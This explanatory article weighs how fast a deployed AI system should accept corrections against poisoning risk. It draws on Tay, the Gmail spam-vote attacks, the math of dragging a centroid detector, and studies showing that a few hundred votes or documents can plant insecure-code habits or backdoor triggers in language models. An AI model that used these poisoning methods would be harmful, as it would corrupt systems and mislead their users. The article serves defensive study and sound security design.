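# How fast a deployed AI system should accept corrections, given that attackers can submit them too

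## What a correction to a deployed AI system is, and how it can be attacked

A *correction* is any change after release that alters how an AI system behaves. It may change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its instructions, its stored memory, its rules or its software. For example, operators retrain language models on users' ratings, reword the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, and send new rules to spam and malware detectors. A *correction channel* is the route by which a correction reaches the running system, and many channels accept material from strangers. A fast channel shortens the time a known fault can do damage, but it also leaves less time to notice that a correction is malicious or mistaken.

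### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later. It presented Tay as a 19-year-old American on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft wrote on Tay's website that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). If that description was accurate, every user was a source of corrections.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay sent its first tweet at 1:14 p.m., according to TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016). That is apparently Lagos time, or 8:14 a.m. on the US east coast. Tay signed off just past midnight. By then it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Some praised Hitler or wished feminists dead.

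In an emailed statement on 24 March, Microsoft attributed the trouble to Tay's learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another statement, which appears in MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), the company blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had occurred within 24 hours of Tay's coming online. He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". PCWorld pointed out that he did not say how the attack worked.

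In 2016 Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, used his blog, Exploring Possibility Space, to reconstruct the attack on Tay. Users of the message board 4chan opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 and spent nearly six hours baiting it, though Thomas thought they achieved little. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found that Tay would echo whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. Thomas gives no time zone, but if he used a mainland US one, Tay stayed online for another four to seven and a half hours.

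People still dispute how much Tay had learned from its users by then. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that learning did not cause the objectionable tweets. He had reviewed tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had dictated almost all the objectionable ones, and he called the command that let them do so a backdoor without proper authentication. Thomas at first believed that dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and reappeared in later conversations. He withdrew the claim after searching for a tweet that reused such a phrase and finding none.

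The evidence that Tay learned from its users comes from replies that nobody dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". MIT Technology Review's reporter got an obscene reply about Taylor Swift after some mild teasing about pop music. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) took the Gervais reply as a sign that Tay had absorbed language from the trolls. The reply is weak evidence for that, because Microsoft had built Tay from public data before launch and the sentence could have come from that data. Thomas read it roughly this way, but he had no access to the code, and Lee's post did not settle the matter. Dictation probably explains most of the worst tweets, and nobody has shown that 16 hours of conversation changed much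 else about what Tay wrote.

If Ottenheimer is right, Microsoft needed to find and remove one command before launch. If Tay did learn from the trolls, Microsoft also needed to limit how quickly strangers could change the bot. Tay would then be a case of *poisoning*, in which an attacker submits data or changes designed to make a system learn or do what the attacker wants. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, gives a plainer example. An attacker submits a legitimate antivirus program to a malware detector as a sample of malware, and the detector learns to block it on customers' machines.

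Poisoning works fastest under *online learning*, where the operator continually updates a model with data that arrive while it is in use. For example, a mail filter may adjust slightly each time someone marks a message as junk. An O'Reilly article argued that any system that constantly trains itself is open to poisoning. It named strong control over the training data as the defence, but described this as difficult and perhaps impossible to achieve.

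### The correction channels

Tay's advertised correction channel was conversation with the public. Operators now use at least six other channels, which differ in what they change, who can write to them and how soon a change takes effect.

Operators can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users to change a model's weights through *preference tuning*, which makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. If users keep approving the shorter of two recipes, the retrained model will tend to give short recipes. Anyone who can use the product and vote can submit corrections this way. As *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes, such a user controls the prompt and the vote but not the wording of the answer, which the model always generates. A vote has no effect until the next retraining, which may be hours or months away. OpenAI reported making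 five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a year (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

Fine-tuning also changes the weights. It is further training of a finished model on chosen examples, which at OpenAI are ideal answers written by people or existing models. The operator's staff choose the examples, so an outsider's material can do harm only if it gets into the collection. Microsoft counts fine-tuning data among the targets of poisoning. Fine-tuning produces a new *checkpoint*, a saved version of the weights that the operator can test, release or restore. Nothing changes for users until the operator releases that checkpoint.

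An operator's staff can correct a chatbot without changing its weights by editing its system prompt, the standing text it receives before each conversation. The new wording can take effect from the next conversation. Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* reasoned that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would not end up like Tay, because system prompts constrain it and xAI had promised to guard them and publish changes. Guarding a prompt reduces the number of people who can edit it but does not slow down edits by those who still can.

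Saved memory is text that an assistant stores about a user or project and uses later. It changes the model's input, usually for one user or one team. The user adds entries, mostly through the assistant, and a web page or document that the assistant reads may also be able to add them. An entry takes effect the next time the assistant loads it.

Detection rules and data files define what a filter looks for, such as bad addresses, suspicious patterns, or the features that a classifier weighs. The vendor's engineers and automated jobs write them, often from samples that customers and strangers send in. The antivirus trick exploits these submissions. Vendors can push a new file to every machine within minutes.

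Software dependencies are packages that the AI system runs on but other people write, and a new version of one can change anything the program does. The package's maintainers can make changes through this channel, and so can anyone who steals a maintainer's password. A change arrives when the operator's machines next fetch the package, which may be the same day if they update automatically. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to list data providers as dependencies alongside open-source software, and to ask how they would verify that each one is trustworthy.

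### Exposure time and detection time

*Exposure time* is how long a known fault stays in the running system before its correction takes effect. Accepting corrections slowly gives the fault more time to do harm. *Detection time* is how long a bad correction goes unnoticed after somebody publishes it or it takes effect. The longer it is, the more harm a hastily accepted correction can do. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows both. Staff needed about two days after the rollout to see the fault, and roughly another 24 hours to restore the earlier model once they had begun.

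Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff between delaying useful corrections and admitting malicious ones. Suppose a mail provider's filter has a known gap that lets through 1,000 phishing messages an hour, and the provider holds every correction for a 12-hour review. Delaying a useful correction then lets through 12,000 extra phishing messages. Suppose also that one correction in fifty is malicious, and that each malicious one lets through 50,000 messages an hour for the 20 hours before anyone notices. That is a million messages, or an average of 20,000 per correction submitted. The review reduces phishing overall only if it catches more than about three in five malicious corrections. If staff could spot a bad correction within two hours of its taking effect, the average would fall to 2,000 messages, and even a perfect 12-hour review would let through more phishing than it prevented.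 A provider that detects bad corrections quickly can therefore accept corrections quickly, at least where the damage is reversible.

Delaying a correction also does no good unless someone uses the time to examine it, and waiting alone can help the attacker. A Microsoft security post warned that malicious data which a system at first treats with low confidence can become trusted over time if it is in the right format and there is enough of it.

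### Three ways a correction goes wrong

An outsider can poison a channel by using it as the operator intended. Tay's trolls, for example, needed only Twitter accounts. According to the same Microsoft post, attackers don't need to break into a dataset they are free to contribute to, and the result may look like an unexplained decline in performance.

An insider, or someone who has stolen an insider's credentials, may make a harmful change directly. Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* describes an attacker who gets into the storage account that holds a face-recognition system's training images and alters them to disguise particular people. Limits on public submissions don't stop this kind of attack, because the change appears to come from the operator.

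Honest staff may also release a change whose effect they did not foresee, as happened with the ChatGPT update. Almost a week after withdrawing Tay, Microsoft accidentally switched the bot back on while working on it, and Tay spammed its followers until the company took it down again.

Accidents are good evidence about how fast a deployed AI system should accept corrections, though security teams often treat them separately from attacks. Microsoft's guide to triaging machine-learning security bugs, for instance, covers only deliberate attacks, although the research behind it also deals with accidents. Accidents are relevant because honest and malicious changes go through much the same checks: tests before release, a reviewer's approval, a trial on a few users, and monitoring afterwards. If those checks miss a large fault that nobody was trying to hide, they are unlikely to stop an equally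 large one from an attacker who has studied them. And if staff need two days to notice an accident that affects every user, they will probably take longer to notice a quiet attack on a few users.

Honest failures show a good deal about how well tests and monitoring work, but very little about access control. An attacker can leave traces that an honest engineer does not, such as a burst of new accounts or a login from an unfamiliar place, and an identity check may catch those even when the change passes every test. Gates that catch clumsy mistakes may also still let a careful attacker through.

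### The means of control

Besides reviewing corrections, the mail provider in the example can limit the harm from bad ones in several ways. It can set an *influence cap*, a limit on how much one person, account or source can change the system, by counting no more than five junk reports a day from any account. The cap works only to the extent that the provider can stop one person from opening a thousand accounts. The provider can also impose a *waiting period*, a minimum age that a change must reach before the provider accepts it. Some corrections cannot wait, so it will probably also want an *emergency path*, a faster route that skips some of the normal delay or review, but this gives attackers a reason to make malicious changes look urgent.

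A *staged rollout* releases a change to a small share of traffic and widens it only if measurements show no problems. The provider might let the new filter handle one message in a hundred for a day and compare complaints. OpenAI's trials of candidate models on a small number of ChatGPT users are similar. The method catches only problems that affect what the operator measures. For example, a filter that blocks one company's invoices will barely change the overall complaint rate.

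*Rollback* returns the system to an earlier version known to work. For example, the provider discards Tuesday's filter and reloads Monday's checkpoint. This stops the damage but doesn't remove its cause. If the false junk reports are still in the training data, Wednesday's retraining will bring the fault back. Marshall and colleagues therefore ask reviewers whether they can quarantine the contaminated data and retrain, as well as whether they can recover an earlier model. The provider must also have kept a checkpoint from before the attack. If it deletes checkpoints after 14 days and a poisoning campaign goes unnoticed for 20, it has no clean version to restore.

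## How far an attacker can drag a detector that learns from incoming data

Slowing down a system's learning has a different effect from limiting how much any one party can teach it. One kind of detector is simple enough to show the difference with a little algebra. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can drag such a detector by feeding it harmless-looking data.

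Suppose the detector protects a web server. It turns each request into a point, for instance by counting its short byte strings, so that similar requests lie close together. The *centroid* is the average of the past points. The detector flags any point further from the centroid than a fixed *radius* r. It treats every other point as normal and uses it to update the centroid. Each accepted request is therefore a small correction, and anyone who can send a request can submit one. The operator tolerates this because normal traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use, and a detector that never updated would raise more and more false alarms.

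The attacker wants the detector to accept a specific malicious request that lies outside the radius. They cannot alter stored points, but they can send new ones that pull the centroid towards the malicious request until that request falls within the radius. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by *relative displacement*, the distance the centroid has moved in the attacker's chosen direction, divided by the radius r. If the malicious request lies 0.2 radii beyond the boundary, the attacker needs a relative displacement of 0.2.

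The attacker's best point lies exactly on the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centroid to the malicious request. The detector discards anything further out without learning from it, and a point closer in moves the centroid less. When the centroid moves, the accepted region moves with it, and the attacker places the next point on the new edge. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows where the centroid is, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate it.

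### Growing memory and constant memory

Let the detector start with n clean points, and suppose for now that the attacker supplies everything that arrives afterwards. If the detector remembers every point, the first attack point is one of n + 1 and moves the centroid by 1/(n + 1) radii. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points the displacement is

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i), which is at most ln(1 + i/n).

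The bound holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. It follows that an attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to move the detector by D radii. With n = 1,000, moving it five radii takes about 147,000 points, and each further radius takes about 2.7 times as many points as the one before. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006.

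As the detector's memory grows, legitimate changes in traffic also move the centroid less and less. Suppose normal traffic shifts to a new average, but by little enough that the detector still accepts it. A detector with 1,000 points in memory needs 19,000 new ones to move its centroid 95% of the way to the new average, and one with 100,000 needs 1.9 million. Kloft and Laskov therefore thought the exponential result was of little practical use.

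With constant memory, each new point always has a weight of 1/n, so the detector moves the centroid 1/n of the way towards it and discards a little of the old average. The centroid covers 95% of the same honest shift in about 3,000 points. But every attack point on the edge now moves the centroid by 1/n radii, however many came before it, so i points move it by i/n radii. An attacker needs 5,000 points to move it five radii, instead of 147,000.

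Changing which stored point the detector discards does not stop the attack. If it discards one at random, the attacker progresses at the same rate on average. If it discards the oldest, as a sliding window does, the attack goes faster because the discarded points lie further back along the centroid's path. By the same recursion, the attacker then needs about 2,700 points to move the centroid five radii. Kloft and Laskov expected better results from discarding the stored point most similar to the new one, because this keeps the stored points varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, however, displacement still grew linearly. It grew faster in data with more dimensions, and with 100 dimensions this rule did worse than simple averaging.

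### A cap on the attacker's share

Real detectors also receive honest traffic, which pulls the centroid back. Suppose that each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability v and that honest points average out at the original centre. When the centroid is D radii away from that centre, an attack point pushes it out by 1/n, while an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is

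v/n − (1 − v)D/n,

which falls to zero at D = v/(1 − v). The expected displacement rises towards that ceiling and never passes it. This agrees with Kloft and Laskov's theorem, in which the displacement after i points, now counting honest ones as well, is v/(1 − v) multiplied by 1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i.

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can therefore expect to move the centroid by no more than about 0.053 radii, however long they continue. With n = 1,000, the centroid moves 95% of that distance after about 3,150 points. Doubling n to 2,000 roughly doubles the number of points to 6,300 but does not change the maximum distance. If the server receives 1,000 requests an hour, the doubling delays the attacker by about three hours. In this model, an influence cap limits how far the attacker can move the centroid, while slower learning only delays the movement.

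| Displacement wanted, in radii | Attack points needed, growing memory | Attack points needed, constant memory | Share of all data needed if honest traffic continues (constant memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

*The point counts assume n = 1,000 and an attacker who supplies all the new data.*

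The ceiling applies only to the average, so chance can carry the centroid past it for a while. For n = 1,000 and a 5% share, Kloft and Laskov's formula allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, nearly half the ceiling. A larger memory does help here, since quadrupling n halves the standard deviation. An attacker who needs the malicious request to get through only once may keep trying until the centroid happens to move far enough.

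The result also assumes that honest traffic keeps the same average and that the detector accepts every honest point. If the average drifts towards the malicious request, the ceiling moves with it. In practice, as the centroid moves, some honest points on the far side fall outside the radius and the detector discards them, which weakens the pull back towards the centre.

The third assumption, that the attacker's share is capped, is probably the hardest to secure. The ceiling v/(1 − v) is the number of attack points per honest point. Suppose an operator accepts one point a day from each account and has 10,000 honest users. The ceiling is then 0.05 radii for an attacker with 500 accounts, 0.2 for one with 2,000, and a full radius for one with 10,000, so the possible damage grows in proportion to the number of accounts the attacker can open or steal.

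### Stopping when false alarms rise

Kloft and Laskov dealt with the discarded honest points by having the operator set a maximum false-positive rate α, the share of honest requests the detector may reject. If the rate exceeds α, the operator assumes an attack is under way and reloads a safe centroid. The expected displacement then stays below (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)), provided that honest data lie symmetrically about the original centre in the direction of the attack. For v = 5% and α = 0.5%, this limit is 0.058 radii, which is almost the same as before but doesn't depend on the detector accepting all honest traffic.

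To use this rule, the operator has to estimate the false-positive rate before training on new data. Kloft and Laskov suggested storing the data, perhaps for 24 hours, until the estimate is reliable. They warned that setting the threshold too low would stop updates almost permanently. An attacker who only wanted to stop the detector from learning might set off the alarm on purpose.

The researchers tested the analysis on ten days of web requests to Germany's Fraunhofer Institute FIRST, using a sample of 2,950 of the 145,069 requests and 69 attacks built from 20 real exploits. An attacker in full control needed to overwrite only 2% to 35% of the detector's 250-point memory, or 5 to about 88 requests, to get an exploit accepted. The detector in this test used the rule that discards the most similar point, which the researchers considered the hardest to attack.

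The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the boundary. At such short distances, the exponential protection of growing memory adds little. As the table shows, a shift of 0.18 radii takes 197 points instead of 180. A cap makes much more difference. By the formula, the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In simulations, the most distant exploit succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. The nearest failed with 4.5%, just under its predicted threshold of 5.5%.

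Kloft and Laskov thought that supplying this share of the traffic could be prohibitively difficult on a highly visible site. But an attacker could easily do it on a small site. If a server gets 1,000 honest requests an hour, even the most distant exploit needs only about 180 attack requests an hour, or three a minute.

### Other learners and other filters

A cap on the attacker's share of the training data may protect the centroid model but not another detector. A 1% share moves that model's centre by about 0.01 radii. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. An attacker could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

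*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compared ways of filtering the examples that reach an online learner. The learner was a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary and adjusts the boundary slightly after each example. The attacker knew the filter and tried to steer the classifier towards a chosen target.

The weakest filter rejected only examples whose features were too large overall. Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker can always get past it quickly, because the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Getting from within 10% of the target to within 1% takes about as many examples as getting from 1% to 0.1%. Having somebody else label the attacker's examples stopped the attack in some cases, depending on whether correctly labelled examples could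 still push the classifier towards the target.

They also tested two filters that compare each example with the average of its class. One measures distance in every direction. The other, called Slab, measures it only along the line between the two class averages, the direction in which moving an example best confuses the classes. Slab was the strongest overall, and in their experiments it could block the attacks while letting through 70% to 80% of the clean examples. Both filters used averages from an initial clean dataset that the attacker could not change, so incoming data could not shift them, whereas it does shift Kloft and Laskov's accepted region.

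An anchored filter of this kind would also change the centroid result. If the detector trained only on points within one radius of the original centre, even an attacker who supplied all the data could move the centroid by at most one radius. But if normal traffic changed permanently, the detector could follow it no further than that until somebody reset the anchor.

An attacker can also do more damage when the task is harder to learn. Wang and colleagues built two extreme cases where the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the first, each clean example contains everything the classifier needs, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each clean example teaches the classifier about only one of them, so the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean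 examples.

Experiments on real data followed the same pattern. With 10% of the stream poisoned, the classifier recovered quickly on a breast-cancer dataset with nine features. On film reviews with 100 features, the attacker caused more errors than there were poisoned examples when the filter was weak. Stricter filtering also threw away clean examples, which slowed the recovery, so the error rate was mostly lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the stream. An operator who accepts corrections very cautiously may therefore reject some of the honest data that would have undone the attack.

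### Certificates against attackers who adapt

Testing a filter against known attacks can't show whether it would stop a cleverer one. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of damage. Most certificates assume that the attacker poisons a dataset once, before training begins, but an attacker who submits corrections to a deployed system can watch how the model responds and choose the next submission accordingly.

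In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) produced certificates for this second kind of attacker. They assume that each incoming example is poisoned with a fixed probability, and that the attacker sees the model's whole history before choosing what to send. They give every possible state of the model a score, then look for the state and poisoned example that maximise the current damage plus the expected change in score. This maximum is an upper limit on the average damage per step in the long run, because the changes in score cancel out over time. The proof works for any scoring rule, but a well-chosen rule gives a lower and more useful limit.

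In their simplest case, which is close to Kloft and Laskov's, the model estimates an average by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new point, with random noise added as a defence. They also certified linear classifiers on pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, with 1% to 5% of the examples corrupted. In these tests, three kinds of attack all did less damage than the certified limit. They also used the certificates to choose how fast the model should learn and how strongly to keep its weights small, balancing ordinary accuracy against the worst case.

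Bose and colleagues also tried the method on a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Developers use such models in preference tuning. This one was a linear model trained on human ratings, with each prompt and answer reduced to 30 numbers. It is far simpler than a modern chatbot, and they left deep learning to future work. Even with a perfect certificate for the reward model, we would not know what a language model might do after training on its predictions. The experiment in the next section attacks language models directly.

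Some certificates cover language models, but under narrower conditions. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a certificate for one method of adjusting a finished model to users' preferences. The number of preferences an attacker must control per round to have a significant effect grows with the square root of the number of users. If a service has 100 times as many users, the attacker needs ten times as many preferences, but they make up a tenth as large a share of the total. An operator who sets a cap as a percentage would therefore have to lower it as the service grew.

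*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), by Wenxiao Wang and Soheil Feizi, proposes training separate classifiers on data from different periods and combining their predictions, which limits how much an attacker can change before being detected. Suppose an operator trains one classifier a day and lets the latest 30 vote on each message. If the poisoning began no more than five days ago, it can have changed at most five votes, so it cannot have reversed a 21-to-9 decision. The guarantee weakens with every day that the attack goes unnoticed. Old classifiers can also outvote new ones, which delays honest corrections.

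*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers attackers who corrupt both the training examples and the inputs the finished model receives. Its method trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise. It can combine limits on the number of corrupted examples with limits on how much the attacker changes each one. As with the capped share, the operator still has to know that real attackers stay within those limits.

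### Mass "not spam" reports at Gmail

Bursztein, who was leading Google's research on abuse at the time, described such attacks on Gmail's spam filter in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not say how many reports each involved, how quickly Google noticed or whether any of them changed what the filter let through. His account is therefore good evidence that attackers use this channel, but little evidence of how well Google's defences worked.

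Bursztein recommended capping the number of training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. He also recommended running a new classifier silently on live traffic and comparing its decisions with the old one's. Before release, the new classifier should also have to correctly classify a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. These two checks could catch poisoning even by an attacker with enough accounts to get around the cap.

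He acknowledged that per-account limits are weak. They are so common that criminals trade accounts and internet addresses on busy black markets to get around them. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, had already found spammers at a large webmail provider using bots to vote "not spam" from stolen accounts. In four months of voting data, they identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had potentially taken over. Even with a cap of five reports per account per day, that many accounts could have submitted 5.5 million reports a day.

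## How one user's votes can change a language model for everyone

Spammers who report their own mail as "not spam" are trying to change how a filter sorts messages. Votes on a chatbot's answers can change what the model writes for every user if the operator retrains on them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, first posted in July 2025 and later revised, Hillel and colleagues tested how much an attacker could achieve with only prompts and votes. A few hundred votes made a small language model prefer false statements in multiple-choice questions. When the model answered in its own words, the votes could still make it write insecure code, but they mostly failed to make it state invented facts.

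### Rewarding one of two answers

Suppose an attacker wants a model to treat the "wag", an animal Hillel and colleagues invented, as real. A model trained on ordinary text will rarely describe a wag, so the attacker has little to upvote. Ordering the model to describe one doesn't help much, because the model then gives the false answer every time and an upvote can't make it more likely. The attacker therefore uses prompts that have the model choose at random between a true and a false statement. The attacker upvotes the false statement when it appears and downvotes the true one.

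A simplified calculation shows why an even split works best. Let p be the probability that the model gives the false answer, and suppose that training adjusts the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). An upvote for the false answer pushes the log-odds up in proportion to 1 − p, and a downvote for the true answer pushes them up in proportion to p. The attacker gets to cast the upvote with probability p and the downvote with probability 1 − p, so the average push per prompt is

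p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 1/2. If the model gives the false answer only 1% of the time, each prompt achieves about a twenty-fifth as much.

Real models came close enough to an even split for the attack. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false answer 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B-beta 68%. Even at 68%, the formula yields 87% of the maximum push. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on any votes, so this shows only that a much stronger model also answers such prompts in the way the attacker needs.

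Their main training method was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a form of preference tuning that learns from single up or down votes. For each prompt x and answer y, it compares the new model with the old one:

r(x, y) = ln(new probability of y given x / old probability of y given x).

Training raises r for upvoted answers and lowers it for downvoted ones. These changes get smaller as r moves far from its starting point, which helps keep the new model close to the old one.

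An update under this rule can also change the model's answers to other prompts, because the same weights produce all of its answers. Making a sentence about wags more likely in one context tends to make it more likely in similar ones. The attacker can increase the similarity by ending the prompt with the question that an ordinary user would ask, such as "What is a wag?"

### What the votes changed

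Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion weights, and cross-checked the results on Qwen. Of the 2,000 examples in the standard training set, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. The researchers simulated the attacker's votes rather than submitting them to a live service.

The researchers first tested preference tuning without limiting the attacker to prompts and votes. When they put false answers directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model new "facts" as well as a new tone. An attacker who could only prompt and vote was less successful, as the table shows.

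| Attacker's aim | Training method | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat an invented animal as real | KTO | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| Repeat fake financial news | KTO | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Write insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Treat an invented animal as real | DPO | 11% | 5% |

*Share of outputs that matched the attacker's aim, with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000. The 65% is for prompts that ended with the ordinary question.*

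The multiple-choice figures overstate the change a user would notice. The test forced the model to pick one of two statements, so the false one only had to become more likely than the true one. If the votes raise the probability of the false sentence from 0.01% to 0.3%, and the true sentence has a probability of 0.2%, the model will pick the false one in the test but still almost always write something else in a free answer. The test also appears to have drawn some false statements from the same file as the training examples, so part of the score may reflect familiar wording.

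Poisoned examples about invented animals and fake news had little effect on open-ended answers, even when they made up 2,000 of 5,000 examples. When they made up 5,000 of 10,000, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. The researchers called this result preliminary and took it as a sign that enough votes would overcome what the model had learned before. It could equally mean that the attack is impractical for facts of this kind, since few attackers can supply half of a provider's votes. The open-ended results are also not quite comparable with the multiple-choice ones, because the researchers changed the training for the open-ended tests to stop the model from breaking down. They used a fifth of the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one.

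Insecure code was the exception. The poisoned votes favoured code that doesn't check a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the traffic. After only 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote such code in 60% of open-ended answers. Programmers often skip this check when testing, so the model had probably seen the pattern many times. Hillel and colleagues suggested that votes can more easily shift a model towards something it can already do than teach it a new concept. If they are right, a provider should worry more about harmful patterns its model has already learned than about new concepts such as invented animals.

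A finding in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) may also help explain the weak open-ended results. A model picks up less of an unwanted behaviour from its training examples if the prompts in those examples ask for it. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish, with an instruction to speak Spanish. When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. They propose that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. A prompt that supplies a false statement about wags may have a similar effect, but this is a guess, because they trained on example answers and not on votes.

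The results were much weaker with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of answers and raises r for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Hillel and colleagues described its effects as comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%, and their wording leaves it unclear whether 11% is the rate itself or the increase. The experiment shows that the attack is not confined to KTO, but not that every method of preference tuning is equally exposed.

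Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a provider that evaluated new checkpoints only with such tests would have released the poisoned models.

### Why the number of votes mattered more than their share

In the fake-news experiment, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Without poisoning, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time. It did so 81% of the time with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones. The poisoned share fell from 10% to 1%, but the increase over the unpoisoned rate fell only from 47 to 39 percentage points.

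Hillel and colleagues' explanation is that poisoned examples all push the weights in the same direction, while clean examples mostly push in unrelated ones. When an ordinary user upvotes a good recipe, for example, the weights change, but a false headline about the stock market does not become less likely. The model also trained on the whole dataset, so adding 10,000 clean votes made training longer without displacing any of the poisoned ones.

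This seems to conflict with the result for the centroid detector, where an attacker with a share v of the traffic could move the centre by at most v/(1 − v) radii on average. But every honest request in that model pulls the centre back, whereas hardly any honest examples in the voting experiments concerned the attacker's subject. Someone who casts 1% of all votes may cast nearly all the votes about wags, and when v is close to 1 the bound is too large to offer any protection. An attacker's influence probably depends on their share of the votes on the subject they are attacking. The overall number of poisoned votes may matter less on a subject that thousands of honest users also vote on. Nobody has tested this properly, because UltraFeedback is a general collection and probably contains little about the headlines used.

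The number of poisoned votes a model trains on also depends on how the provider selects its data. Suppose a provider receives a million votes, 100 of them from an attacker. Training on every vote would include all 100 poisoned ones, while a random sample of 10,000 would include one on average. With a fixed sample size, the expected number of poisoned votes depends on the attacker's share of all votes received.

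Larger experiments on other kinds of training also found that the number of poisoned examples matters most. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

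The same held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The added examples were ordinary, harmless instructions, so they taught the model nothing about how to treat the trigger, just as votes on recipes teach it nothing about wags.

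Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. Another copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, and training on those examples alone mostly ties the German tendency to the task. Adding ordinary examples of the same task, without the tendency or the name, would then lead the model to tie the tendency to the name instead.

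The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with old-fashioned bird names, a model trained on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones answered in a 19th-century manner 77% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total, the figure was 8%. When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger from the number lists, the effect disappeared. Their results therefore apply more to hidden backdoors than to attacks meant to change the answers to everyone's ordinary questions.

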